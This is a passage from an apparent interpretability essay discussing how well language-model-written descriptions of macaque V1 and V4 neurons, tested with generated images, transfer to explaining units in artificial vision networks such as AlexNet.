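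A harder test would show each neuron the pictures generated from another neuron's description. Many V1 neurons might respond strongly to any high-contrast stripes at the right angle, so one description could work for most of them. As indirect evidence, Lad and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of neurons responded to photographs, and how similarly they responded to generated pictures. The two measures had a correlation of 0.49 in V4 but only 0.25 in V1. V1 descriptions therefore seem to lose more of what distinguishes one neuron from another, as the formula view predicts.

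The descriptions failed most clearly for suppression in V1, where 48 per cent of the neurons reached the lowest 1 per cent of their range and 40 per cent didn't even reach the lowest 10 per cent. The choice of threshold therefore hardly affects the results. The descriptions seem to have worked well for about half the neurons and hardly at all for most of the rest. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different patterns may suppress a V1 neuron, too many for one description, or that language models and image generators handle fine differences in angle and spacing badly. They can't tell which explanation is right.

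### From neurons to network units

The twins are artificial networks, so the results apply more directly to artificial units than the word "neuron" suggests. The V1 twin predicts each neuron's response from a weighted combination of the channels in the first layer of ConvNeXt, an image classifier. Each simulated neuron is a unit under the broad definition that Oikarinen and colleagues use. Words can therefore describe at least part of what activates some units built from early-layer features.

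The success rates don't carry over to single channels in AlexNet, because the researchers chose the weights to match real neurons, whereas an AlexNet channel has whatever role helps classify images. The researchers also kept only well-predicted neurons, which excluded about half of those recorded in V4 and a sixth of those in V1, and the excluded neurons may be harder to describe. The descriptions might also work less well on images unlike those in ImageNet, which supplied the photographs, was used in training the V4 twin, and probably influenced Gemini and Imagen.

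The failure with suppression matters less for the many network units whose output cannot be negative. AlexNet, for example, sets negative activations to zero, so a description of a unit's output needs to cover when the unit is active but not which images would suppress it most.

The procedure would need few changes, since Gemini's instructions already describe the neuron as one "in a vision model". Researchers could run it on AlexNet's first and fifth layers, with and without the rotation step, and compare how much the results drop in each layer when the step is left out. If orientation is the main thing words fail to describe, the drop should be much larger for first-layer units.

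### Which claim the tests address

Tests with generated pictures can help test the claim that no adequate description exists. They don't show whether a single adequate word exists, because the macaque descriptions are whole paragraphs, or whether people would agree on a phrase, because one language model wrote all the descriptions.

The V1 results for activation are evidence against the claim that no adequate description exists, but they don't refute it for any one neuron. The descriptions predicted some of the images that would activate a neuron when a search supplied the angle, but Lad and colleagues didn't test whether they also rule out the images that wouldn't. The failures with suppression are weak evidence for the claim, since a better writer or image generator might succeed. Object units have to meet the same standard, and "Monarch butterfly" doesn't adequately describe a unit that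 72 Monarchs fail to activate, no matter how many raters would accept the label.
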